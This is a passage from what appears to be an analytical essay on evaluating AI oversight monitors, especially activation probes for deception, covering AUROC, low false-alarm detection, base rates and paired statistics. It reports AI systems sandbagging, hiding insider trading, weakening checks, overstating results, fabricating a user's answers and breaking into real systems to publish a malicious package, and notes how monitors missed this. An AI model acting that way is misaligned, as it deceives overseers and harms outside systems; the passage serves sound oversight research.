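The probe for false reports that Zhang and colleagues tested has a similar curve. For its AUROC of 0.979, the normal model predicts detection rates of 71%, 79% and 89% at false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. The probe caught 19%, 57% and 100%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943. The model predicts detection rates of 46%, 57% and 72% for it at the same false-alarm rates, and it caught 18%, 36% and 74%. For both detectors, the model greatly overestimates detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

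The comparison is not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but detections per episode, and a harmless episode with many turns has many chances to raise an alarm. The AUROC limits how large this effect can be. Pairing each of the 37 false reports with each of the 295 harmless episodes gives 10,915 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the harmless episode scores higher in about 229 of them. At the strictest threshold the probe missed 30 of the 37 false reports, so each harmless episode above the threshold accounts for at least 30 of those wrongly ordered pairs. At most seven harmless episodes, or 2.4%, can therefore have been above it. The model predicts 81% detection at that rate, so the difference in counting does not explain the shortfall.

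Mistakes in the training labels may contribute to such shortfalls. The undated post *roc regularities* compares a text classifier trained on 50,000 correctly labeled examples with one trained on the same examples after 20% of the labels were flipped. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell only from about 93% to 90%. But with the threshold set to catch 99% of the positive examples, the share of negative examples correctly left unflagged fell from 76% to 31%. Those figures come from the end of the curve where false alarms are common, but the post also reports a marked decline at the low-false-alarm end. Labels for deception are likely to include some mistakes, because researchers often have to rely on a language model to produce them, as Zhang and colleagues did.

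### Four monitors at fixed thresholds

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the most systematic comparison of AUROC and detection. Its author, Xueping Gao, took four prediction tasks, set each threshold on one group of harmless cases, and measured the detection and false-alarm rates on new data. Gao chose the thresholds with a safety margin, so that chance variation in the first group would be unlikely to push the true false-alarm rate over the limit.

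The tasks were to recognize high-stakes requests and to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey instructions hidden in a tool's output, and whether a browser agent would fail at its task. The table shows the results for the main probe in each of the first three tasks, using activations alone. The last column shows the result of applying the normal model to the AUROC and the false-alarm rate that Gao measured.

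| Task | AUROC | Intended limit on false alarms | Measured false alarms | Detected | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.945 | 5% | 1.0% | 50% | 47% |
| High-stakes request | 0.945 | 10% | 2.0% | 65% | 58% |
| Coming refusal | 0.934 | 5% | 1.8% | 72% | 52% |
| Coming refusal | 0.934 | 10% | 8.7% | 78% | 78% |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 0.803 | 5% | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | – |
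| Obeying hidden instructions | 0.803 | 10% | 18.7% | 53% | 62% |

In the browser task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 harmless cases for setting the threshold. That was too few to support a false-alarm limit of either 5% or 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms.

Gao's target was 80% detection at both limits, and no monitor reached it. The paper presents this as evidence that a high AUROC does not make a usable alarm. That is true, but the first four rows are also fairly encouraging. At 1.0% false alarms, the probe for high-stakes requests did about as well as expected from its AUROC, and at 1.8% the refusal probe did 20 points better than expected from its own. Some requests in the refusal test had also appeared in the training data, but when Gao left them out, the probe still caught 71% at 1.8% false alarms. The normal model is a tolerable first guess here.

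It fails for the monitor that caught none of 38 cases, a second probe for the hidden-instructions task that averaged the activations over the whole prompt instead of reading the last token. The probe's AUROC of 0.922 and its detection rate of zero measure different things, and Gao declines to plot them on the same graph. The agent attempted each case ten times. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold applies to cases, and a case raises a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts scores above the threshold.

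If each harmless attempt independently had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, about 40% of cases with ten harmless attempts would have at least one. To keep that figure to 5%, the rate per attempt must be about 0.5%. The normal model with an AUROC of 0.922 would still catch more than a quarter of the bad attempts at that rate, so the stricter threshold does not fully explain the detection rate of zero. With only 38 cases, however, that result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

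### Measuring only the part that matters

One remedy is to measure only the part of the ROC curve where the overseer would operate. The partial AUC is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate, often divided by the largest possible value so that a perfect detector scores 1. The two ten-episode probes from the first section both have an AUROC of 0.58, but their partial AUCs differ. Scaled this way, and up to a false-alarm rate of one third, the probe that ranks a bad episode first has a partial AUC of 0.25, and the one that ranks a harmless episode first has 0.125. Guessing would average 0.167.

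Gao also trained a version of the refusal probe to maximize the partial AUC up to 10% false alarms. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing between the two probes by AUROC would therefore have selected the one with fewer detections and more false alarms at that threshold.

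This shows that AUROC and usefulness can move in opposite directions. It is poor evidence that training for partial AUC helps in general, because Gao had already seen the test results when trying it, and a separate version aimed at a 5% false alarm rate reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Where the practice of reporting low false-alarm rates comes from

Privacy researchers ran into the same problem some years earlier. A membership-inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that most earlier work had judged such attacks by average accuracy or AUROC.

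"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" uses two imaginary attacks to show why average accuracy can mislead. Both try to determine whether a person's data was used to train a model. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, since 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. But the first seriously breaches the privacy of a few people, while an attacker learns practically nothing about anyone from the second.

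They found something similar when they ran a simple real attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held back. The attack guesses that a picture was in the training data if the classifier makes only a small error on it. It was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the largest errors, it was always right in guessing that the picture was not in the training data. Nearly all its useful information was about pictures outside the training set, as in the last row of the table of five detectors.

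Judging attacks by average accuracy had also led people to prefer the wrong ones. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, the simple attack had an average accuracy of 59.4% but identified 0.0% of the training pictures at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An attack by Long and colleagues, which flags only unusual pictures, had an average accuracy of 53.5% but identified 2.2% at the same false-alarm rate.

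They recommended reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and always showing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary graph, all false-alarm rates below 1% fall in the leftmost hundredth of the width, which is too narrow to read. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, they fill half the width, because each factor of ten takes up the same space. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes detection at low false-alarm rates as the usual way to judge such attacks.

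*PSA*, a post by a researcher with a background in differential privacy, urged alignment researchers to report detection rates at 0.1%, 1% and 5% false alarms and to include a graph with both axes logarithmic. The author had been reading Anthropic's account of its sleeper-agent probes, whose AUROCs were so close to 1 that they hardly distinguished one probe from another. A reply to the post supplied the detection rates and the graph for those probes.

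Researchers have since followed parts of this advice. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the detection rate at 1% false alarms alongside the AUROC, and notes that this rate can matter more than the AUROC where monitoring is costly and the stakes are high. The AUROC can also understate how well a detector does when few false alarms are allowed. In the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the probes and a language model reading the agent's text had fairly similar AUROCs, but at 1% false alarms, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the most elaborate probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage had begun than the language model did.

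A handful of high-scoring harmless episodes can greatly change the detection rate at a single threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses the area under the ROC curve with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. It takes this measure from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study of low-compute jailbreak detectors by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. If a perfect detector scores 1 on this measure, guessing scores about 0.02, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.58 scores about 0.04 under the normal model. This shows the weakness of the signal more clearly than the AUROC does, where guessing scores 0.5, but an overseer who has settled on a threshold still needs the detection rate there.

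### A strong probe, and what happened on other data

Some probes for deception have caught nearly all deceptive responses with few false alarms. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, roughly 45 times the share that the normal model predicts for a detector with an AUROC of 0.58.

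These two sets of figures use different harmless examples. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the same test sets, whereas the 1% false alarm rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception. At an AUROC of 0.96, the normal model gives only 56% detection at 1% false alarms. If the harmless cases were honest answers about the same insider trades, a detection rate of 95% might well come with more than 1% false alarms. Unrelated chat is a sensible comparison for a general chat service, but honest trading would be a better one for a company whose agents trade shares all day. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the performance promising but insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

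*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the basic result. It rebuilt the probe for the same model, set the threshold using 1,000 ordinary instructions, and tested the probe on role-played deception. The AUROC was 0.963, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms was 86.7%. The paper describes this as a match with the original, although the detection rate is below the original range of 95% to 99%.

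Results on other kinds of lie are weaker. Cooney and colleagues found that this type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on models told to lie, but 0.75 on models trained to lie. Under the normal model, that drop reduces the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 33% to 8.5%. The newer probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, with a median AUROC of 0.90 on the same seven types of trained liar, would raise it to about 30%. The true rates could be well above or below these estimates, because a model trained to tell one particular kind of lie may produce the tightly clustered scores for which the normal model fails.

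## What does an alarm mean when the behaviour is rare?

Suppose a company's agents complete a million episodes, ten of which are bad, and the company sets its probe to a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 999,990 harmless episodes then produce about 10,000 false alarms. Under the normal model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.58 catches 2.1% of bad episodes at that setting, or 0.2 true alarms on average, and has about an 80% chance of missing all ten. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches five of them, but a reviewer still has to check about 2,000 alarms for each bad episode found.

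Precision is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of episodes that are bad.

### Bayes' rule and the odds form

Write b for the base rate. Among N episodes, b × N are bad and produce b × N × TPR true alarms. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless and produce (1 − b) × N × FPR false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N and gives Bayes' rule:

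precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

For the stronger probe, this is 0.00001 × 0.5 / (0.00001 × 0.5 + 0.99999 × 0.01), or about 0.0005.

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of bad episodes for each harmless one. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives

odds after an alarm = b/(1 − b) × TPR/FPR = odds before × likelihood ratio.

In the example, the odds before an alarm are 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio is 2.1 for the weaker probe and 50 for the stronger one. An alarm from the weaker probe raises the probability that an episode is bad from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 48,000, and an alarm from the stronger one raises it to about 1 in 2,000. A likelihood ratio of 50 is strong evidence by most standards, but an episode flagged by the stronger probe is still almost certainly harmless.

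The absence of an alarm is even less informative. It multiplies the odds that an episode is bad by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), which is 0.989 for the weaker probe, so an episode the probe has passed still has about a 1 in 101,000 chance of being bad. The company could truthfully say that more than 99.999% of the episodes its probe cleared were harmless, but the share of harmless episodes was almost the same without the probe.

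### How low would the false-alarm rate have to be?

Half of the alarms are true when the odds after an alarm are 1 to 1, which requires

FPR = TPR × b/(1 − b).

If ten episodes in a million are bad, a detector that catches all of them can raise at most ten false alarms per million episodes (a rate of 0.001%) if at least half of its alarms are to be correct. If it catches only half of the bad episodes, the limit falls to five false alarms (0.0005%).

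Raising the threshold to reach such a rate also reduces detection. Under the normal model, when the threshold is high enough to give even odds that an alarm is real, the probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about one bad episode in 6,000. To catch half of the bad episodes at a false-alarm rate of five in a million, a probe would need an AUROC of about 0.9991. Even odds require a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, but for the probe with an AUROC of 0.58, the ratio rises only from 2.1 at a 1% false-alarm rate to 3.0 at 0.01%.

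These figures depend heavily on the shape of the ROC curve. If the AUROC of 0.58 came from a probe that detected 16% of bad episodes perfectly and scored the rest at random, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would give 100 false alarms and 1.6 true ones. About one alarm in 63 would then be true, compared with about one in 34,000 under the normal model.

### Intruders and spies

Computer security researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to software that searches logs for break-ins. The example is a network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records, and one security officer with other duties.

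Grouping the records into events of ten records each gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. If the software catches both intrusions and raises one false alarm per 1,000 events, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and 2% of all alarms are true. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, the officer gets one a day, and two thirds of all alarms are true. If the software then caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would still be true, so the false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Axelsson concluded that a useful system needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 and doubted that any system could achieve this while catching half of the intrusions. An earlier evaluation had seemed to show that low false-alarm rates were possible, but developers could train their systems on data very similar to the test data. Many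 probes are also tested on data very similar to their training data.

The requirement also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. The expanded version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), assumes that the officer can cope if about half of the alarms are false. Nobody had tested this on security staff, but research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would have lost all trust in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring alarms even if there were few enough to check them all.

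Polygraph tests are a closer parallel, because they are also meant to detect deception from something other than a person's words. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated the results if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which it considered better than polygraphs achieve in practice. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the report's counts.

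| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Likelihood ratio | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 4.9% |

The report also applies the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. Of those who fail, between 83% and 98% are guilty, depending on the threshold. The odds of guilt before the test are 1 to 1, so the odds after a failed test equal the likelihood ratio, which is 5 to 1 (83%) at one threshold and 51 to 1 (98%) at the other.

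The base rate affects precision far more than the other quantities that determine it. According to the National Research Council, if one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the threshold is set to catch half of the spies, a test with an AUROC of 0.80 wrongly implicates 232 people for each spy it catches. Raising the AUROC to 0.90 reduces this to 70, whereas keeping it at 0.80 and testing a group in which half the people are guilty reduces it to 0.23. With an AUROC of 0.58, catching five of ten spies among 10,000 employees would mean failing about 3,900 loyal employees.

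The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs do much better than chance when investigators ask about a specific incident, but judged them too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It warned that beating chance does not by itself make a test worth using.

### Many checks in one episode

An agent can take hundreds of actions in one episode, and a monitor that checks each of them has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. If each check of a harmless episode has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability that n checks all stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate for the whole episode is therefore

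1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per check, this gives 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

Successive checks of one agent are unlikely to be independent, because the activations reflect much of the same context each time. Without independence, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out, the false-alarm rate for the episode can be anywhere from p to n × p (capped at 100%). It is p if the same episodes set off every check, and n × p if no episode sets off more than one. Ten checks at 5% can thus produce a rate anywhere from 5% to 50%. If an episode that sets off one check is more likely to set off the others, the rate will be below the roughly 40% expected from independent checks, but the overseer has to count alarms on whole episodes to find out how far below.

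Repeated checks give a monitor more chances to catch bad episodes too, but this helps only if the bad behaviour shows up in many of the checks. If the 0.58 probe makes ten independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags 9.6% of harmless episodes. When all ten checks of a bad episode carry the signal, the probe catches 19% of bad episodes, so the likelihood ratio stays at about 2. When only one of the ten carries it, the probe catches 10.5% and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, which means an alarm is only slightly more likely in a bad episode than in a harmless one.

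### How often do agents misbehave in real use?

An overseer needs to know a behaviour's base rate to work out what an alarm means, and the rates that developers and evaluators published in 2026 vary widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and reported some of the highest rates. In a public collection that supplied many of those sessions, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening or bypassing a check on its work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating what it had achieved.

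A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool, which returned an empty answer each time. For every question, the agent recorded a specific answer as the user's decision, in a file that later agents would treat as binding. This is serious misconduct for a coding assistant, but far from a catastrophe.

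Transluce used a language model to judge the sessions, so Bayes' rule also applies to its measurements. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of the harmless sessions as severe, about half of the cases it found would be false. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a second model argue against each severe finding and checked disagreements themselves. The judge probably also missed some cases, since it is hard to notice what an agent has left out. Almost half of the severe cases of bypassing checks came from a single user, whose instructions contained unusually detailed review rules that an agent could break. With a different mix of users, the rate could easily have been half as high.

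Anthropic (2026) found a far lower figure when it searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training rather than from customers. It was looking for cases like four it had already found, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulated and cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious.

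Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an attack. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs came to light after that search, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic later recreated the kind of situation in which the PyPI attack happened, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The three rates are for similar behaviour and differ mainly in what counts as an opportunity.

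The search also shows how an overseer can cope with very low precision. Its first stage looked only for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. About one in 1.3 million of these was from a serious incident. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts because there were too many for any human team to read. Axelsson's demand that about half of the alarms be true was based on how many false alarms a human officer would tolerate, so it is less compelling when a language model does the first review. The reviewing model's mistakes then become important. Anthropic found that the monitors it had built to read models' reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the PyPI attack, because they treated the attacking model's repeated claim to be in a simulation as true.

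Some published rates are also not measured per episode. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of what Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single model outputs), or one in 500,000. If an episode contains 100 completions, the rate per episode could be as high as one in 5,000, by the same bounds that apply to repeated checks. That is still far below Transluce's 1.8% for severe overstatement, though the two studies covered different models and used different definitions.

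*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to forecast such rates before releasing a model. OpenAI runs the new model on a representative sample of real conversations and looks for misbehaviour in its answers. It registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking, such as lying about its use of tools, before it could check them against real use. In a related test based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, OpenAI found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the rate it later observed. That is impressive, since the most common failures were about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. But when behaviour is rare, an alarm's precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so an 11-fold error in the predicted rate causes a nearly 11-fold error in the estimated precision.

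For more serious incidents, there is often only a list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own publications, three from an OpenAI post and two that companies shared anonymously. Nobody can calculate a rate from these because the number of episodes they came from is unknown. Anthropic may have a larger share only because it publishes more. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not notice or report.

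### Catastrophes that nobody has observed

If a catastrophe has never happened, an overseer can at best estimate an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is b per episode, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent episodes is (1 − b)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when b is about 3/n. A million episodes without a case therefore rule out rates above about three in a million at the 95% confidence level, but they do little to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion or zero.

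That calculation assumes somebody would have noticed every bad episode. If reviewers investigate only the alarms, and the detector catches a share s of the bad episodes, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). With the 0.58 probe at a 1% false-alarm rate, s is 0.021, so a team that investigated all 10,000 alarms in a million episodes and found nothing could rule out only rates above about 145 in a million. Investigating 10,000 random episodes and finding nothing would have ruled out rates above 300 in a million. For the same amount of work, the weak signal gives a limit about half as high, which matches its likelihood ratio of 2.1.

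An overseer cannot detect behaviour this rare by counting alarms. The probe raises about 10,000 alarms per million episodes whether ten episodes are bad or none are, and the count varies by about 100 by chance from one million episodes to the next. Even if the overseer knew the false-alarm rate exactly, it would take about 19,000 bad episodes to raise the count by 200, enough to stand out from this variation.

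More fundamentally, the limit of 3/n applies only to episodes like those already observed. Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote secure code until the prompt gave the year as 2024. A million clean episodes from 2023 would have been no evidence about 2024, when every copy of the model would have changed its behaviour at once. Episodes from copies of one model lack the independence that the formula requires. The limit would also fail for a model that behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test.

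Estimates of catastrophic risk therefore depend partly on judgement. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused largely by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. Public use mostly provides evidence about the conditions the model has already met. The National Research Council had made a similar rough estimate for spies in the FBI. Only one major spy had been caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history, and the Council concluded that the share of agents who were major security threats was almost certainly far below 1%, even if many had never been caught.

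### The same alarm at different base rates

The table shows how the meaning of an alarm changes across plausible rates of the behaviour. The middle columns use the normal model with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half of the alarms would be true, for a detector that catches half of the bad episodes.

| Bad episodes | True alarms, AUROC 0.58 | True alarms, AUROC 0.95 | False-alarm rate needed |
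|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 485 | 1 in 21 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 2 million | 0.0000005% |

Transluce measured rates of severe misconduct by coding agents close to 1 in 50. At those rates, a reviewer could reasonably read every alarm from the stronger probe. For a catastrophe that happens once in 100 million episodes, neither probe's alarms would be worth reading one by one, and no realistic test could confirm that a detector had the false-alarm rate in the last column.

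An overseer can sometimes work with a higher base rate by using the probe only where trouble is likely, much as the police give polygraph tests to suspects rather than to everyone. Fayyazi and colleagues' early forecast applies at such a moment, just after an agent has read a prohibition that it goes on to break in 2% to 13% of ordinary runs. With a likelihood ratio of 2.1, an alarm at that point raises the probability of a violation to between 4% and 24%. Moving from a base rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 multiplies the odds by about 2,000, while replacing the 0.58 probe with one that has an AUROC of 0.95 multiplies them by only 24. But the overseer needs some other way to recognize these moments, and the probe cannot catch violations at other times.

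## What does a significant result on a small paired sample show?

The calculations so far have started from an AUROC measured on separate episodes, but many small experiments use matched pairs instead. Researchers build perhaps twenty pairs, each with a bad case and a harmless twin that differs in one respect, and test whether the bad case tends to score higher. The p-value can be tiny even when the signal would hardly work as an alarm.

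### Why researchers pair cases

A probe's score varies with many things besides misbehaviour, such as the task's subject, length and tools. If the bad cases come from one kind of task and the harmless ones from another, any of these could explain a difference in scores. Paired tasks, such as the two versions of each CAPE-Bench task, share these features, so a consistent difference within pairs points to the one thing the researchers changed.

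Pairing also removes noise. A tutorial for psychologists, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, illustrates this with invented data on ten people recognizing words. They take 649 milliseconds on average when a related word comes first and 666 when an unrelated one does. This 17-millisecond difference is small compared with the variation between people, since the times in each condition have a standard deviation of more than 50. But the differences between each person's two times have a standard deviation of only 17.7, and nine of the ten people are slower after an unrelated word.

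Dividing the mean difference, 17, by the standard deviation of the differences, 17.7, gives a paired effect size of 0.96, which psychologists would call large. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the times themselves, about 55, gives a separation of 0.31, which they would call small. If the times were probe scores, the AUROC would be 0.595, because the time after an unrelated word is longer in 59.5 of the 100 possible comparisons between the two columns (counting a tie as half).

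### Four tests and their null hypotheses

The table applies four common tests to these ten people. All the p-values are two-sided.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The differences average zero | 0.014 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences are spread symmetrically around zero | 0.014 |
| Permutation test within pairs | The two labels in each pair are interchangeable | 0.016 |
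| McNemar's test | When the twins get different verdicts, either direction is equally likely | 0.5 |

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, 17.7/√10, which gives t = 3.04. The test assumes that the differences are independent and, in a sample this small, roughly normal.

For the Wilcoxon test, the researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The only negative difference, −13, has rank 4, so the total is 4. If each sign were a coin flip, 7 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would give a total of 4 or less, and counting both directions makes 14. *Robot Trajectories Comparison* gives the null hypothesis as symmetry around zero, while *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes it as a median of zero. Lopsided differences can have a median of zero without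 being symmetric around it, so a small p-value does not always mean that the median differs from zero.

The permutation test uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. Swapping the labels within pairs in every possible way gives 1,024 data sets, and 16 of them have an average difference at least as far from zero as the real one.

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no result for each case, so suppose that any time above 650 milliseconds raises an alarm. Six people then raise an alarm after an unrelated word and four after a related word, but only two people's results differ between the two conditions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* explains that the exact version of the test uses only these discordant pairs and treats each as a coin flip. Here both pairs differ in the same direction, which would happen half the time by chance. Even when all discordant pairs go in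 the same direction, the exact test needs at least six of them to give a p-value below 0.05. The mid-p test, a less strict version, needs five, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer it for small samples.

McNemar's test is the closest of the four to actual monitoring because it uses yes-or-no alarms, as an overseer does, and here it finds almost no evidence of a difference. The other three show convincingly that the scores of twins differ. None of the four tests measures how well a single score identifies a bad case when there is no twin to compare it with.

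### How 20 pairs can give p = 0.0007 at an AUROC of 0.58

Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to a separation d of 0.2855. Suppose that the scores of twins have a correlation r of 0.95, about the same as in the word experiment. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores as

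√(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂).

With both standard deviations equal to 1, this is √(2(1 − r)) = √0.1, or about 0.32. The paired effect size is therefore

d/√(2(1 − r)) = 0.2855/0.316 ≈ 0.90.

If the mean difference within pairs is 0.90 times the standard deviation of those differences, twenty pairs give t ≈ 0.90 × √20 ≈ 4.0 and a p-value of about 0.0007. The bad case scores higher than its harmless twin in Φ(0.90), or 82%, of pairs. When a bad and a harmless case come from different tasks, the bad one scores higher 58% of the time.

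Only the correlation changes in the next table. It shows the result for a typical sample of twenty pairs, in which the estimates match the true values.

| Correlation between twins | Paired effect size | p-value | Pairs in which the bad twin scores higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 61% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 67% | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0007 | 82% | 0.58 |
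| 0.99 | 2.02 | below 0.0000001 | 98% | 0.58 |

How closely the researchers matched the twins thus strongly affects the p-value but not the AUROC. An ordinary t-test on the same forty scores, ignoring the pairing, would have given p = 0.37. Without twins, the researchers would have needed about 400 bad and 400 harmless cases to reach t = 4.0.

The reverse calculation is more worrying for readers of such a study. They can divide t by the square root of the number of pairs to get the paired effect size, 0.90, but they need the correlation between the paired scores (r) to convert that into an AUROC. The same published result could come from a signal with an AUROC of 0.54 (if r = 0.99), 0.58 (if r = 0.95) or 0.74 (if r = 0.5).

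Statisticians disagree about whether an effect size should depend on the study's design. Lakens describes two sets of scores, averaging 7.7 and 8.7, for which a standard measure, partial eta squared, is 0.26 if the scores come from different people and 0.71 if they come from the same people. Those who think the design should not matter consider the paired figure an overestimate. Others argue that differences between people are irrelevant to the hypothesis and that the purpose of the paired design is to remove them. The second view suits a researcher who wants to know whether a prohibition changes a model's activations, but an overseer needs the first because live episodes arrive one at a time. In the twin example, 95% of the variation in scores comes from whatever twins share, so a high score usually shows only that the task tends to produce high scores.

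### Could an overseer supply the twin?

An overseer who could subtract a reference score for the same task would regain some of the advantage of pairing. In the table, each reference run is assumed to be harmless and to match the live episode as closely as a twin does, with a correlation of 0.95.

| Reference | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 2.1% |
| One harmless run | 0.74 | 7.7% |
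| Average of five harmless runs | 0.80 | 12% |
| Average of very many harmless runs | 0.82 | 15% |

A single reference gives an AUROC of 0.74 rather than 0.82 because the overseer's problem is harder than the experimenter's. The experimenter knows that one of the twins is bad and only has to pick which. The overseer has to judge whether an episode is bad after subtracting a reference that has noise of its own. If the correlation between the episode and the reference is below 0.5, subtracting a single reference adds more noise than it removes, and the detector does worse than it would without one.

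References are easiest to obtain for routine work. A company whose agent prepares the same cloud bill every month can store the scores from earlier runs and compare each new score with their average. Somebody has to check that the earlier runs were harmless, because if the agent had misbehaved in all of them, the comparison would hide the problem.

An overseer can also construct a reference on the spot, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do by subtracting the probe's score for a "no" from its score for a "yes". If an agent has just read a prohibition, the overseer could copy the context, delete the prohibition and run the model on the copy, without letting it act. The overseer would need to know which sentence to delete. The difference between the two scores would show how the prohibition changed the activations, but it might not show whether the agent will obey, because the agent has read the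 prohibition in either case.

The AUROC of 0.58 for Fayyazi and colleagues' early forecast already compares only episodes with the same model and task template, so subtracting an average for each template would barely change it. Any gain would have to come from a closer reference, such as earlier runs of the same scenario.

### How uncertain is an AUROC from 20 cases of each kind?

Without pairing, a small sample says very little about the AUROC. Write A for the AUROC, and m and n for the numbers of bad and harmless cases. The formula that Hanley and McNeil used for the CT scans gives the standard error as the square root of

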